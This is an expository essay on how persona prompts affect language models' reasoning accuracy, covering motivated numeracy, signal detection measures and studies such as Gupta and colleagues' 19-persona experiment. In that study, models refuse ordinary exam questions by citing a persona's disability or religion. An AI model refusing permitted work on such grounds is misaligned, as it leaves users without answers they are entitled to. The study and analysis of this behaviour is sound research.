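The size of the effect also varies. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, used a table about mask mandates and infections. Among the 1,016 participants who received no payment for a correct answer, accuracy rose by 4.4 to 4.8 points for each standard deviation increase in how well the data suited a person's politics. A typical conservative and a typical liberal given the same table would therefore differ by about 9 points, far less than the 25 to 45 points in the original study.

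Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they could not reproduce the numeracy effect. A guest post published by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), whose website hosts Kahan's home page, questioned whether the replication was convincing, and Chung and colleagues consider its sample weaker than those of the other studies. The safest conclusion for persona research is that no single estimate from human studies can serve as a benchmark, and that a persona described as good at statistics need not be more partisan than one described as bad at it.

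### The crossed design and its contrast

Kahan and colleagues' four tables make up a crossed design, with evidence for and against each side on a political and a neutral topic. Call a table congenial if its correct answer suits the persona and uncongenial if it doesn't. With A for the share of correct answers, the contrast is

(A_political, congenial − A_political, uncongenial) − (A_neutral, congenial − A_neutral, uncongenial)

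Neither party has a position on skin cream, so a "congenial" skin-cream table is just one with its headings in the same order as the congenial political table. Subtracting the difference between the two orders on this neutral topic removes anything that makes one order easier on every topic, such as a habit of trusting the left-hand column. Averaging the contrast over a Democratic and a Republican persona removes the effect of expectations they share, because a table congenial to one is uncongenial to the other.

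Gustafsson and colleagues' second experiment provides real data for the calculation. Instead of asking about gun control, they asked whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns with more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms. They compared people who scored high and low on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that measures attachment to authority, tradition and conservative values. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the first attempt.

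| Correct answer | Prayer rooms, high scorers | Prayer rooms, low scorers | Skin cream, high scorers | Skin cream, low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase (extremism or rashes) | 64.1 | 46.9 | 37.0 | 65.1 |
| Decrease (extremism or rashes) | 31.1 | 65.8 | 41.7 | 57.5 |

An increase in extremism fits the high scorers' views, and a decrease fits the low scorers'. On the prayer-room problem, accuracy averaged 65% when the table matched participants' views and 39% when it contradicted them, a difference of 26 points. The same calculation for skin cream gives −6 points, so the contrast between the two problems is 32 points. When participants saw the problem again with percentages in the table, the contrast fell to about 14 points. With around 40 people in each cell, both contrasts have a margin of error of roughly 20 points, though the fall was significant in the researchers' analysis.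 Practice may explain part of the fall, because no group repeated the problem without the percentages.

Even a topic chosen as neutral can favor one answer. In the first experiment, high scorers solved the skin-cream problem 68% of the time when the correct answer was that the cream worked, but only 36% of the time when it was that the cream made rashes worse. Few people expect a rash cream to make rashes worse, so Gustafsson and colleagues recommend a topic on which either result would be equally plausible.

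The same design separates some of the rival explanations in a persona study. Suppose that a model with no persona reads 90% of the tables correctly for either order of the headings. The figures below are invented.

| Explanation | Political, congenial (%) | Political, uncongenial (%) | Neutral (%) | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The persona has no effect | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Imitated incompetence, random errors | 65 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
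| Imitated incompetence, guesses favour its side | 95 | 45 | 70 | 50 |
| Recited attitude in every run | 100 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Recited attitude in 40% of runs | 94 | 54 | 90 | 40 |
| Reasoning distortion | 94 | 54 | 90 | 40 |

Simple imitated incompetence lowers accuracy on both topics and leaves the contrast at zero. But a persona that can't follow a table may still have to answer, and on a political topic it could guess in its party's favour. In the third row, the persona can't follow the data in half of the runs. In those runs it picks its own side on guns and guesses at random on skin cream. This makes the contrast large, and only the lower neutral accuracy reveals the incompetence.

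### When reciting a side looks like misreading

The last two rows of the table are identical. In the recital row, the persona ignores the table it is given in 40% of runs and gives its party's usual answer, which is always right on congenial tables and always wrong on uncongenial ones. In the other 60%, it reads the table with the model's normal 90% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 90 = 94% on congenial tables and 0.6 × 90 = 54% on uncongenial ones.

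In the distortion row, the persona uses the numbers every time, but accepts a first impression that suits it and rechecks one that doesn't. If this happens to produce the same two accuracies, the contrast is also the same, and extra runs can't distinguish the explanations. A 40-point contrast shows that the persona's politics affected its answers, but not that they affected how it read the table.

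Researchers who study people have the same difficulty. Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, distinguish motivated learning, in which people draw the wrong conclusion from the data, from motivated responding, in which they report a welcome answer whatever they have learned. They showed participants a gun-ban table with the same numbers, then took it away before offering some of them a small payment for accurately reporting what the data supported. Because the offer came afterward, it could not affect how anyone had read the table.

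The payment narrowed the partisan gap, so part of the apparent misreading came from how people chose to answer. Participants also showed little bias in recalling the numbers. But the payment made them more sceptical of studies with unwelcome results, so some of the bias moved from how they read the table to how they judged its credibility. The sample was narrow, since according to Chung and colleagues it included no one with low numeracy and only 17% were conservatives.

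Some people may not realise that they are answering a factual question. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found that payments and on-screen appeals for accuracy significantly reduced partisan differences in reports about the economy. They conclude that many partisans treat such questions as requests for an opinion. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) emphasise guessing more. When they removed features that encourage guessing from questions about political facts, the gap between the parties was about 40% smaller. A model given a persona could take the question as a request for the persona's opinion, in which case clearer instructions should help, or it could portray someone who is guessing, in which case easier tables should help.

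### Measuring the lean separately from the skill

Opposite biases can produce the same accuracy score. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish two kinds of case, replaces that score with two numbers. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the answers track the evidence, and the criterion (c) measures how far they lean towards one answer regardless of the evidence.

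Take "the ban reduced crime" as the thing to detect. The hit rate, H, is how often the persona reports a reduction when the table shows one. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often it reports a reduction when the table shows the opposite. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. A negative c means a lean towards reporting a reduction, and a positive c means a lean against it. In this invented example, half of the tables show a reduction.

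| Persona | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Republican | 0.70 | 0.10 | 80% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| Person bad at reading tables | 0.65 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The Democrat and the Republican are equally accurate and equally good at telling the two kinds of table apart, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. But they lean in opposite directions, and each reads 90% of the tables that suit its side correctly and 70% of those that don't. The person who is bad at reading tables has much lower sensitivity and no lean.

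The criterion, like a rating, has to be compared with the no-persona baseline. A hit or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1, which a capable model can easily produce, makes its z-score infinite. To avoid this, researchers can use harder tables or adjust the rates slightly, for example by adding half a case to each count.

These measures help detect recital only in its extreme form. A persona that recites its side in every run has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is zero and its answers do not depend on the table. The Republican persona that recites in 40% of runs has a hit rate of 0.54 and a false-alarm rate of 0.06. Its d′ is about 1.7, compared with 2.6 for the model without a persona, and it leans strongly against reporting a reduction. The persona with distorted reasoning has the same rates, and therefore the same d′ and c, so the researcher has to change the task to tell the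 two personas apart.

### Stronger evidence, separate questions and new topics

One useful change is to vary the strength of the evidence, by widening or narrowing the gap between the two percentages in the table. Suppose the distortion takes the form of a higher standard for unwelcome evidence, which is a fixed shift in the criterion. Suppose also that doubling the strength of the evidence doubles the model's sensitivity. Starting from the same 54% accuracy on uncongenial tables, recital and distortion then lead to very different results:

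| Strength of the evidence | No persona | Recites in 40% of runs | Higher standard for unwelcome evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original | 74% | 44% | 29% |
| Original | 90% | 54% | 54% |
| Double | 99% | 60% | 92% |
| Triple | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The reciting persona never scores above 60%, because it ignores even overwhelming evidence in 40% of runs. The persona with the higher standard of evidence accepts the unwelcome conclusion once the evidence is strong enough, and it does worst when the evidence is weak.

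Whether the test works depends on how the persona distorts its reasoning. A persona that swapped the column labels whenever the result was unwelcome would misread strong and weak tables equally often, so it would resemble the reciting persona. A model might also recite less readily when the answer is obvious. Evidence from human participants is mixed. Adding percentages to the table substantially reduced the bias in Gustafsson and colleagues' second experiment, but they describe an earlier attempt in which making the numbers easier left most of the bias.

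Asking two questions instead of one makes it harder to mistake a persona's opinion for its reading of the data. The researcher can ask what the table shows, making clear that only these figures count, and separately ask what the persona believes about gun bans. A Republican persona may correctly answer that crime fell more often in the cities with a ban, and add that it still doubts that bans work. If errors that appeared under a vaguer question disappear when the question is clearly about the table, they were probably opinions rather than misreadings.

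The researcher can also ask for the two percentages. A persona that correctly gives 75% and 84% but picks the wrong conclusion made its mistake after the arithmetic. It is better to ask for the percentages in separate runs, because writing them down could reduce the bias, as seeing them did for Gustafsson and colleagues' participants.

New topics make it harder for a model to recite a party line, because its training text doesn't contain one. A prompt could describe an invented rule about warehouse lighting, with the persona's party supporting it in a random half of the runs and opposing it in the rest. This resembles Hubeny and his colleagues' experiment with Team Spain and Team Greece. The prompt still gives the persona a side to repeat, so the researcher would also need to vary the strength of the evidence. The table also needs new numbers, because a model may reproduce a memorized answer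 to a famous table.

### Belief bias in logic problems

Logic problems are another kind of scored task. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. People often confuse validity with truth, an error psychologists call belief bias. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

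In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested people and several models, all now old, on newly written problems. Many were syllogisms, in which two premises lead to a conclusion. People and models were more accurate when the believability of the conclusion agreed with the logic, mainly because they called arguments with believable conclusions valid whether or not they were. For most, answers depended more on the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. On a much easier task, which asked what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, believability had no significant effect on accuracy, so a test for this bias has to be reasonably difficult.

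These models had no personas, so the bias was part of their default behaviour. A persona could change which conclusions the model treats as believable. Consider two invented arguments:

- All laws that keep guns from violent people save lives. Some background-check laws keep guns from violent people. Therefore, some background-check laws save lives.
- All laws that save lives are popular in cities. Some background-check laws are popular in cities. Therefore, some background-check laws save lives.

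Suppose two arguments reach the same conclusion, one that Democrats tend to favor, but only one argument is valid. A Democratic persona with belief bias would tend to accept both, and a Republican persona with the same bias would tend to reject both. Each would get one right, so their overall accuracy would be the same.

A test that used only the invalid argument could make the Republican persona seem better at logic. If the model without a persona already finds the conclusion believable, it may wrongly accept the argument, and the Republican prompt may correct that error for the wrong reason. A balanced test needs valid and invalid arguments for conclusions that suit each party, plus arguments of the same forms with neutral content. The neutral content could be nonsense words, though Lampinen and colleagues found that both people and models leaned slightly towards calling nonsense arguments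 valid.

### When relying on prior beliefs is reasonable

Critics of this line of research object that it is often rational to let prior beliefs affect how one judges new evidence. Suppose someone is 90% sure, for good reasons, that gun bans reduce crime, and then sees a table that is four times as likely to appear if bans increase it. Multiplying the prior odds of 9 to 1 by the evidence's likelihood ratio of 1 to 4 gives odds of 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69%. This person should still believe that bans reduce crime, but with less confidence.

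A careful reader also has more reason to doubt the gun table than the skin-cream table. In the fictional medical trial, researchers decided who would get the cream, whereas cities choose to adopt bans, perhaps because crime is already rising. The evidence in both tables is modest, since a standard significance test gives a p-value just under 0.05. A persona that answers "I still think bans work" after seeing a table that suggests otherwise has not necessarily reasoned badly.

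Gustafsson and colleagues reply that participants are asked what the numbers show, so a wrong answer is irrational wherever the bias came from. This is convincing if participants understand the question that way. Prior and colleagues' results suggest that many people don't, in which case they may be giving a reasonable answer to a different question. Gustafsson and colleagues also argue that people's existing beliefs probably came largely from motivated reasoning, such as choosing news that suits them. That argument is weak for a persona, whose beliefs come from the prompt and the model's training text.

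Prior beliefs can even justify a lean in reading the table itself if the reader is unsure of the arithmetic. In signal detection theory, the criterion that gives the most correct answers is

c = ln(P_increase/P_reduction)/d′

where the two probabilities are how often the reader expects tables to show each result. Someone with a d′ of 1.81 who expects two tables in three to go against the ban should adopt a criterion of ln(2)/1.81 ≈ 0.38. This is exactly the lean of the Republican persona in the earlier example, so a lean of that size could come from an expectation about what studies usually find, with no wish for a particular answer.

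The researcher can test this by stating in every prompt that half of the tables show each result. The best criterion is then zero for both personas, and expectations no longer justify favoring either result. The researcher can also give the personas an equally firm expectation about a neutral topic, such as that most trials of a certain cream have failed. If they misread unexpected results about the cream as often as unwelcome results about guns, the cause is a general reliance on expectations, not anything specific to politics.

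## What personas do to accuracy on reasoning tests

Few studies have used a crossed design to test personas on political evidence. Most research on personas and accuracy uses exam questions in subjects such as physics, law and programming. Models often get fewer of these questions right when they play a persona, and researchers have tended to call the drop a bias in reasoning. Whether it is a bias depends on which questions the model gets wrong when it plays the persona.

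In this invented example, a model with no persona gets 80% of every kind of question right, and a Republican persona gets 72% right overall. The lost 8 points could be spread in very different ways:

| Pattern | Physics | Farming | Gun data that suit the persona | Gun data that don't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform drop | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Stereotyped drop | 64% | 80% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
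| Drop only on unwelcome conclusions | 80% | 80% | 80% | 48% | 72% |

A uniform drop suggests that the role instruction interferes with the task regardless of the persona. In a stereotyped drop, the model performs as if Republicans were weak at science but knew about farms. That is evidence of prejudice in the model, but the persona isn't interpreting evidence to favor its side. The errors depend on whether the persona would like the answer only in the last row, and even there it may be reciting its party's position. Average accuracy is the same in every row, so a study that reports only that figure can't distinguish these patterns.

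### An early study of 19 personas

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of this kind, though the models it tested are now old. It assigned 19 personas to ChatGPT-3.5, from "a physically-disabled person" to "a lifelong Republican", and tested each on 24 datasets with about 4,200 questions in total. Twenty-two of the datasets came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school, university and professional subjects, and the other two covered sports and Python programming. Each persona took every test three times under each of three role instructions, and the model had to show its working.

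The researchers also tested a persona described only as "Human". The model's accuracy with this persona did not differ significantly from its accuracy with no persona, so taking on a role did not by itself make this model less accurate, which is evidence against a uniform drop across personas.

When prompted to answer as a physically disabled person, ChatGPT-3.5 was over 35% less accurate than when prompted to answer as a "Human". The study's drops are relative, so a fall from 60% to 39% correct is a drop of 35%. The religious persona did about as badly, while the man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant drop. Drops varied widely by subject, with the religious persona's accuracy falling by 69% in college chemistry but 11% in world history.

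Partisan personas differed less, though still noticeably on some tests. The lifelong Republican scored 17% lower than the lifelong Democrat on professional law and 14% lower on programming. The Trump supporter scored 49% lower than the Obama supporter on programming and 27% lower on moral scenarios. Programming answers aren't political, so a persona's dislike of the right answer can't explain the programming gaps, but a stereotype that Trump supporters are less skilled could.

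Gupta and colleagues report bias in 80% of the ChatGPT-3.5 personas, meaning a significant drop in accuracy on at least one dataset. This is a lenient test, because each persona could show such a drop by chance on any of 24 datasets. They then tried 12 of the personas on three other models, with one instruction and one run. Overall accuracy differed significantly from that of the "Human" persona for 5 of the 12 personas (42%) in GPT-4-Turbo, 10 in Llama-2-70B and all 12 in a version of ChatGPT-3.5 released five months after the one first tested. The differences in GPT-4-Turbo were also much smaller, but its Trump supporter persona still scored 15% below its Obama supporter persona on some datasets.

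### Refusals that cite the persona's identity

Many of the errors were refusals to answer, which the researchers call abstentions. In 58% of the disabled persona's errors, the model declined to answer and cited the disability, for example by saying that it was "unable to perform physical calculations". When the researchers asked the same model directly whether disabled people are worse at maths, it rejected the idea. Abstentions made up 49% of the religious persona's errors and 35% of the atheist's, but less than 11% for personas defined by politics, race or gender.

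Refusals alone could account for the whole average drop in accuracy, provided that the questions the disabled persona attempted were of ordinary difficulty. Suppose the "Human" persona got 60% of the questions right. The disabled persona would then get 39% right and 61% wrong, and refusals would account for 58% of those errors, or about 35 questions in every 100. It would have attempted the other 65 and got 39 of them right, which is 60%, the same rate as the "Human" persona. The result is similar if the "Human" persona's accuracy is anywhere between 55% and 65%.

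Some refusals were based on belief rather than ability. The religious persona declined a science question because answering "goes against my religious beliefs". The atheist persona declined a question about the absolute poverty line, saying it did not believe in a line drawn by a higher power. These crude portrayals of belief may help explain why the atheist persona's accuracy dropped significantly on more than four-fifths of the datasets, although few people stereotype atheists as bad at science.

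### Questions that both personas answered

To check for effects other than refusals, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas on only the questions that both had answered. The gap between the able-bodied and disabled personas shrank, as the arithmetic above suggests, but large gaps remained across the pairs. The researchers conclude that stereotypes also affect the model's reasoning when it does answer, where they are harder to notice.

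Comparing accuracy only on the questions both personas answered is a sensible check, but each refusal removes a question from the comparison, so the gap depends partly on whether the model refuses or answers wrongly. Suppose the able-bodied persona gets 100 questions right, and the model portrays the disabled persona as unable to do 40 of them. If it refuses 30 and gets 10 wrong, the shared set has 70 questions, and the disabled persona gets 86% of them right. If it refuses 10 and gets 30 wrong, the shared set has 90 questions, and the figure is 67%. The supposed incapacity is the same in both cases, but the gap more than doubles, from 14 points to 33.

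The individual results are also noisy, because this analysis used a single instruction and a single run. Gupta and colleagues highlight a 39% drop from the Obama supporter to the Trump supporter in college mathematics, a dataset with 99 questions. If the two personas got 36 and 22 questions right, for example, the drop would be 39%, but the 14-point difference in accuracy would have a margin of error of about 13 points. This result is also one of the most striking from up to 120 combinations of dataset and persona pair. In the results averaged over nine runs, college mathematics isn't among the five datasets the researchers list as most biased for this pair, and the fifth dataset on that list has a drop of 17%. Much of the 39% drop is probably due to chance or to the instruction.

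Even a precise measurement of the gap on shared questions would not show what causes it. An actor playing a poor mathematician can either refuse to do a sum or get it wrong as part of the same performance.

### What the role instructions asked for

The instructions encouraged this kind of role-play. One read, "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." The others required "strict accordance with the nature of this identity" and staying true to the role's "characteristics and attributes". A model that associates disability with being bad at maths will do badly at maths in this role if it follows the instructions.

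Gupta and colleagues rightly point out that none of their 19 personas justifies a lower score. The model's portrayal of disabled people is false and insulting, but the model may still be able to solve the problem while portraying someone who can't. The size of the drop also depended on how the instruction was worded. Under one of the three instructions, the disabled persona's average drop was 53%, compared with 40% across all three.

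The attempts to remove the bias give better evidence about its cause. The researchers added various sentences to one of the instructions and tested two pairs of personas on four datasets each. Averaging the relative drops over the four datasets gives these figures:

| Addition to the instruction | Able-bodied to disabled | Atheist to religious |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 53% |
| Don't refuse to answer | 48% | 51% |
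| Don't make stereotypical assumptions | 35% | 40% |
| Treat the role's competencies as equal to any human's | 25% | 59% |
| Make every effort, within the scope of the role | 39% | 83% |
| The persona is "an expert in the subject" | 50% | 20% |
| The persona has a named profession, such as historian | 6% | 1% |

Naming a profession nearly closed both gaps because it changed the persona. A disabled historian knows history, so the model can stay in role and still answer correctly. Forbidding stereotypes left the persona unchanged, and the model had to work out which of its assumptions were stereotypes. If it wrongly treats "religious people don't know physics" as a fact about the role, the instruction gives it no reason to drop that assumption.

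The request for more effort had the most revealing effect, widening the religious persona's gap from 53% to 83%. If the persona had been clouding the model's reasoning, this request should have helped or done nothing. But it also reminded the model to stay within the role's scope, which should have made a model that was acting play the role more strongly, and that seems to have happened. The same request made little difference to the disabled persona, and calling the persona an expert without naming a profession helped only one of the two pairs. With four datasets per pair, some of this unevenness is probably noise.

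The idea that the model imitates incompetence therefore fits most of the findings, but a couple of results fit it less well. Personas that combined two badly affected identities, such as a physically disabled religious person, scored higher than either identity alone. If the model were adding up supposed weaknesses, they should have scored lower. Perhaps the model associates the stereotype with the short, familiar label, and a second trait weakens that association.

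*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) tested models that were told to play people who were good or bad at maths. Accuracy with the good personas mostly stayed within 5.6% of the no-persona baseline, since a model can't gain knowledge by pretending to have it. The bad personas lowered accuracy, noticeably so in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which is direct evidence that models can give wrong answers to fit a persona. But GPT-3.5 was among the models that changed least, which is odd because a GPT-3.5 model failed far more often when playing a disabled person than when the prompt asked for failure. Most of the disabled persona's errors were refusals, and refusing may be easier for a model than faking a wrong solution.

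### What would count as distorted reasoning

The profession test suggests a way to tell imitated incompetence from distorted reasoning. Giving a persona the relevant skill in the prompt should remove errors caused by its supposed ignorance, but not those caused by partisan distortion. A Republican statistician can read a table, but may still look harder for flaws when the table supports gun control. If naming the profession removes a partisan gap, the model was probably imitating someone who couldn't do the task. If errors on neutral topics vanish but errors on unwelcome results remain, distortion becomes more likely, although recital is still possible.

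Gupta and colleagues did not sort their questions by whether a persona would welcome the right answer, so their averages can't show this pattern. But they released about 1.5 million model outputs. Researchers could have people of both parties mark which answers each side would prefer on the questions about law, politics, sociology and morals, then check whether the Republican and Democratic personas err in opposite directions. The sample might be small, because few exam questions are partisan enough. Researchers with access to a model's internals could also use methods such as activation patching, which swaps internal states between runs.

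### Personality traits, agents and games

Later studies have moved beyond demographic labels and multiple-choice exams. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) altered neuron activity instead of using role instructions. The researchers identified neurons whose activity differed between text that expressed a personality trait strongly and text that expressed it weakly, then amplified or suppressed those neurons while the model worked. They tested high and low levels of five traits, including openness and extraversion, on six benchmarks.

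In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings lowered accuracy on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Low extraversion caused the largest drop, averaging 39.5 percentage points. All ten also raised average scores on a test of following instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. No prompt told the model to imitate anyone's abilities, so the drops in reasoning can't come from obeying such a request. But high and low levels of the same trait both damaged reasoning, which suggests a mostly uniform drop caused by interfering with the network. Altering the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the damage is related to personality. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the effects on reasoning almost disappeared.

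Chen and colleagues also compared the direction of the effects with predictions from research on people, such as that openness is associated with better reasoning. The direction matched in 14 of 19 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, random guessing would match at least 14 about 3% of the time. But they share models and benchmarks, so the result is weaker evidence than the 3% figure suggests.

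Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. They assigned 23 personas, defined by gender, race or origin, religion or profession, to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The five tasks included a card game, online shopping and writing database queries. The largest drop was in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 with no persona and 45.0 with the persona of a person from Africa. Scores on database and operating-system tasks typically changed by 2 to 5 points.

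The researchers see human stereotypes in these results, but the card game results support that interpretation unevenly. DeepSeek-V3 did improve by 5.8 points with the White persona. In Qwen3, however, the White persona had the largest drop of the six race and origin personas, at 23.8 points. In GPT-4o-mini, the persona from America had the largest drop, at 19.1 points. All six personas did worse than the baseline in both of those models. The baseline also left out the opening exchange in which the user assigns a role and the assistant accepts it. Without a placebo persona, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the identity.

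Some of the other differences are small in absolute terms. Cao and colleagues attribute the male persona's 12% relative drop on household tasks to stereotypes about men and housework. But the scores on those tasks are all multiples of two points, as they would be if there were 50 tasks, and the drop would then be a difference of three tasks.

A persona can also change how a model talks with little effect on what it does. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) had 50 personas compete in a game of world conquest similar to Risk. Before the game, the model set priorities, such as how strongly to favour attacking weaker neighbours, for a program that then chose the persona's individual moves.

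When GPT-4o set the priorities directly, the personas' results barely correlated with how strategic their descriptions sounded (0.08 and 0.05 in two runs). In two other runs, the persona first answered a personality questionnaire and the researchers converted its answers into priorities, which gave higher correlations of 0.49 and 0.40. In one of these runs, a geopolitical strategist came top and a giggling young child came last, as we would expect if stereotypes lowered performance in the game. But the personas' rankings in the two questionnaire runs correlated at only 0.28, so an individual persona's rank means little. The difference between the methods still suggests that a null result may reflect how the researcher elicits the behaviour.

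Models do not always favor the groups that stereotypes would predict, either. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, used the same instruction to mirror a persona's "knowledge and abilities" in discussions between two agents about graduate-level science questions. They wrote the opening answers in advance, so the persona could not affect their quality. In an initial experiment, the pair was 8.4% more likely to settle on an answer when it came from a woman persona than when the same answer came from a man. Across their tasks, agents without a persona tended to trust men and White personas less than others. Someone who saw only that the men's answers were adopted less often might wrongly infer that the male persona had reasoned worse.

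### Personas that reproduce human errors

Researchers who want to simulate people want models to make some of the same errors people do. In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) wrote 45 problems that included fallacies, syllogisms and judgements of guilt, and collected 30 people's quick and considered answers to each. Respondents chose among six options, from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true". The models answered each problem ten times, either with no personality or with a different short description each time, such as anxious and stressed or calm and confident.

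The ten personalities matched the spread of human answers at least as well as the plain prompt did on the six-option scale, and much better in some models. Weighting the personalities to fit the human data helped slightly more. On a three-option version, the advantage was inconsistent.

The gain may have come from variety alone. Ten different prompts usually produce more varied answers than one prompt repeated ten times, which would offset some of the flattening, so ten placebo personas might have worked as well. The researchers compared whole distributions and did not check whether anxious people make the same mistakes as the anxious persona. The study is therefore evidence that a mixture of personas can approximate a mixture of people, but it offers little evidence about how any one persona reasons.

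### Expert personas and factual accuracy

Even an expert persona can make a model less accurate on factual questions. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. They also cite an earlier test of 162 roles that found no reliable benefit.

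Without a persona, the small model Mistral-7B correctly gave 35/36 as the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. When prompted to act as a maths expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3 instead of one. Expert personas did, however, improve writing, formatting and information extraction, and a "safety monitor" persona increased refusals of harmful requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that role instructions push a model towards following directions at the expense of recalling facts. This is only a possible explanation, but it fits the finding that longer persona descriptions reduced accuracy more and improved safety more.

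Stereotyping can't explain a drop of three to five points under a flattering description, since nobody stereotypes a maths expert as bad at maths. A drop of that size under a demographic persona may therefore not reflect a stereotype about the group. Gupta and colleagues measured drops of a third or more, which are far too large to dismiss in this way, and their "Human" control makes a cause other than stereotyping less likely for ChatGPT-3.5.

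Unlike the other models Hu and colleagues tested, the two trained on a reasoning model's output scored higher on reasoning, coding and science with every persona, relevant or not. The researchers attribute this to the extra text prompting longer reasoning. The same persona can therefore raise accuracy in one kind of model and lower it in another.

### What researchers have retested on newer models

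Several further studies have tested whether an irrelevant identity can change accuracy, with mixed results. Cao and colleagues found large changes in models from 2024 and 2025, mainly in one game. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested three recent models on labelling hate speech with and without demographic personas. The best-performing personas stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the baseline, but that comparison leaves out the worst-performing personas, so it can't rule out larger drops.

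Nobody appears to have repeated Gupta and colleagues' full design, with demographic personas, exam questions and a count of refusals that cite identity, on models released in 2026. The 58% figure describes one version of ChatGPT from 2023, so we can't assume that current models still refuse to do sums when given the persona of a disabled person. The stereotype may also persist even though refusals have become less common or less blunt. The effect of naming a profession still needs testing on current models too, and the test would be inexpensive to run.

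Researchers have tested how well 2026 models stay in character. In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid single traits in profiles with hundreds of other details, then gave the model an everyday errand that never mentioned the trait. A vegan persona, for instance, had to order dinner. Gemini 3.8 Flash acted in line with the trait in 84.7% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra in 82.1%. When the same errand was presented as a survey, a chat, a website and a desktop program, models were consistent across all four only 38% to 64% of the time. The benchmark scores choices rather than correct answers, but its results suggest that a current model may act on a single trait hidden in a long profile, possibly including one it associates with low ability.

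Playing someone who knows less seems to be harder. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models struggle to "unknow" facts that a persona would not have learned, or to solve a problem by a wrong method that real people use. The digital twins described earlier also answered factual questions better than the people they imitated.

Lee, Lee and colleagues measured this kind of leak in GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models (*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, 2026). They paired 178 obscure but real products, ingredients and organisations with invented ones with similar-looking names, such as "psyllium husk" and "psyllyer humb". They told the models that the persona had never heard of the item. When they checked two of the models with 96 questions each, the persona never claimed to know a real item. Yet across five models, personas rated real items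 with a good record 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than their invented counterparts.

For items with a bad record, the average difference was close to zero because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Personas rated hazardous household chemicals 0.57 points below their invented twins, as if they knew about the hazard, and disreputable brands 0.63 points above theirs, perhaps because a real name sounds more familiar. The invented names may not be perfect matches, since some could sound pleasant or dangerous in themselves. Even so, when a persona says it doesn't know something, that is poor evidence that the knowledge no longer affects its answers. The same may be true when a persona says it can't read a table.

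## Whether the model reasons wrongly or plays someone who does

When a persona gives a wrong answer that favours its side, a scored task records the same error whether the model reasoned wrongly or played someone who does. In one version of the gun table, crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and 16% of those without, so the data support the ban. If a Republican persona answers that the data count against the ban, the model may have compared the percentages correctly and then written what it expects a Republican to say. Or the persona may have changed the comparison, for example by making the model stop at the raw counts, where crime rose in about three times as many ban cities as it fell in.

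The difference matters because Pate and colleagues define motivated reasoning in terms of how someone handles evidence while reaching a conclusion. A model that reads the table correctly but misreports it has handled the evidence well, so the term doesn't fit, even if the answer is partisan. The term fits better if the persona changed how the model made the comparison, although that wouldn't prove a motive.

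### The role-play view and its rival

On the role-play view set out by Shanahan and colleagues, the model has no beliefs or goals of its own that evidence could threaten. It writes what suits the character, and a partisan character misreads tables on partisan issues. This easily explains why changing one word of the prompt can switch which party the model's misreading favours. A model with its own political motive should not switch sides so readily.

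An actor has opinions offstage, but Shanahan and colleagues write that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down". On their account, the helpful assistant that reads the table correctly is another role. Their view therefore leaves open whether the model made the correct comparison while playing the Republican and hid the result.

The rival position is that a distortion is real if it controls the output, whatever its origin. If the persona's party determines which numbers the model compares, the process that produced the answer was biased, even if the model was simulating someone. A model playing an accountant really does add up the figures, so a model that calculates badly in another role should also count as really calculating badly.

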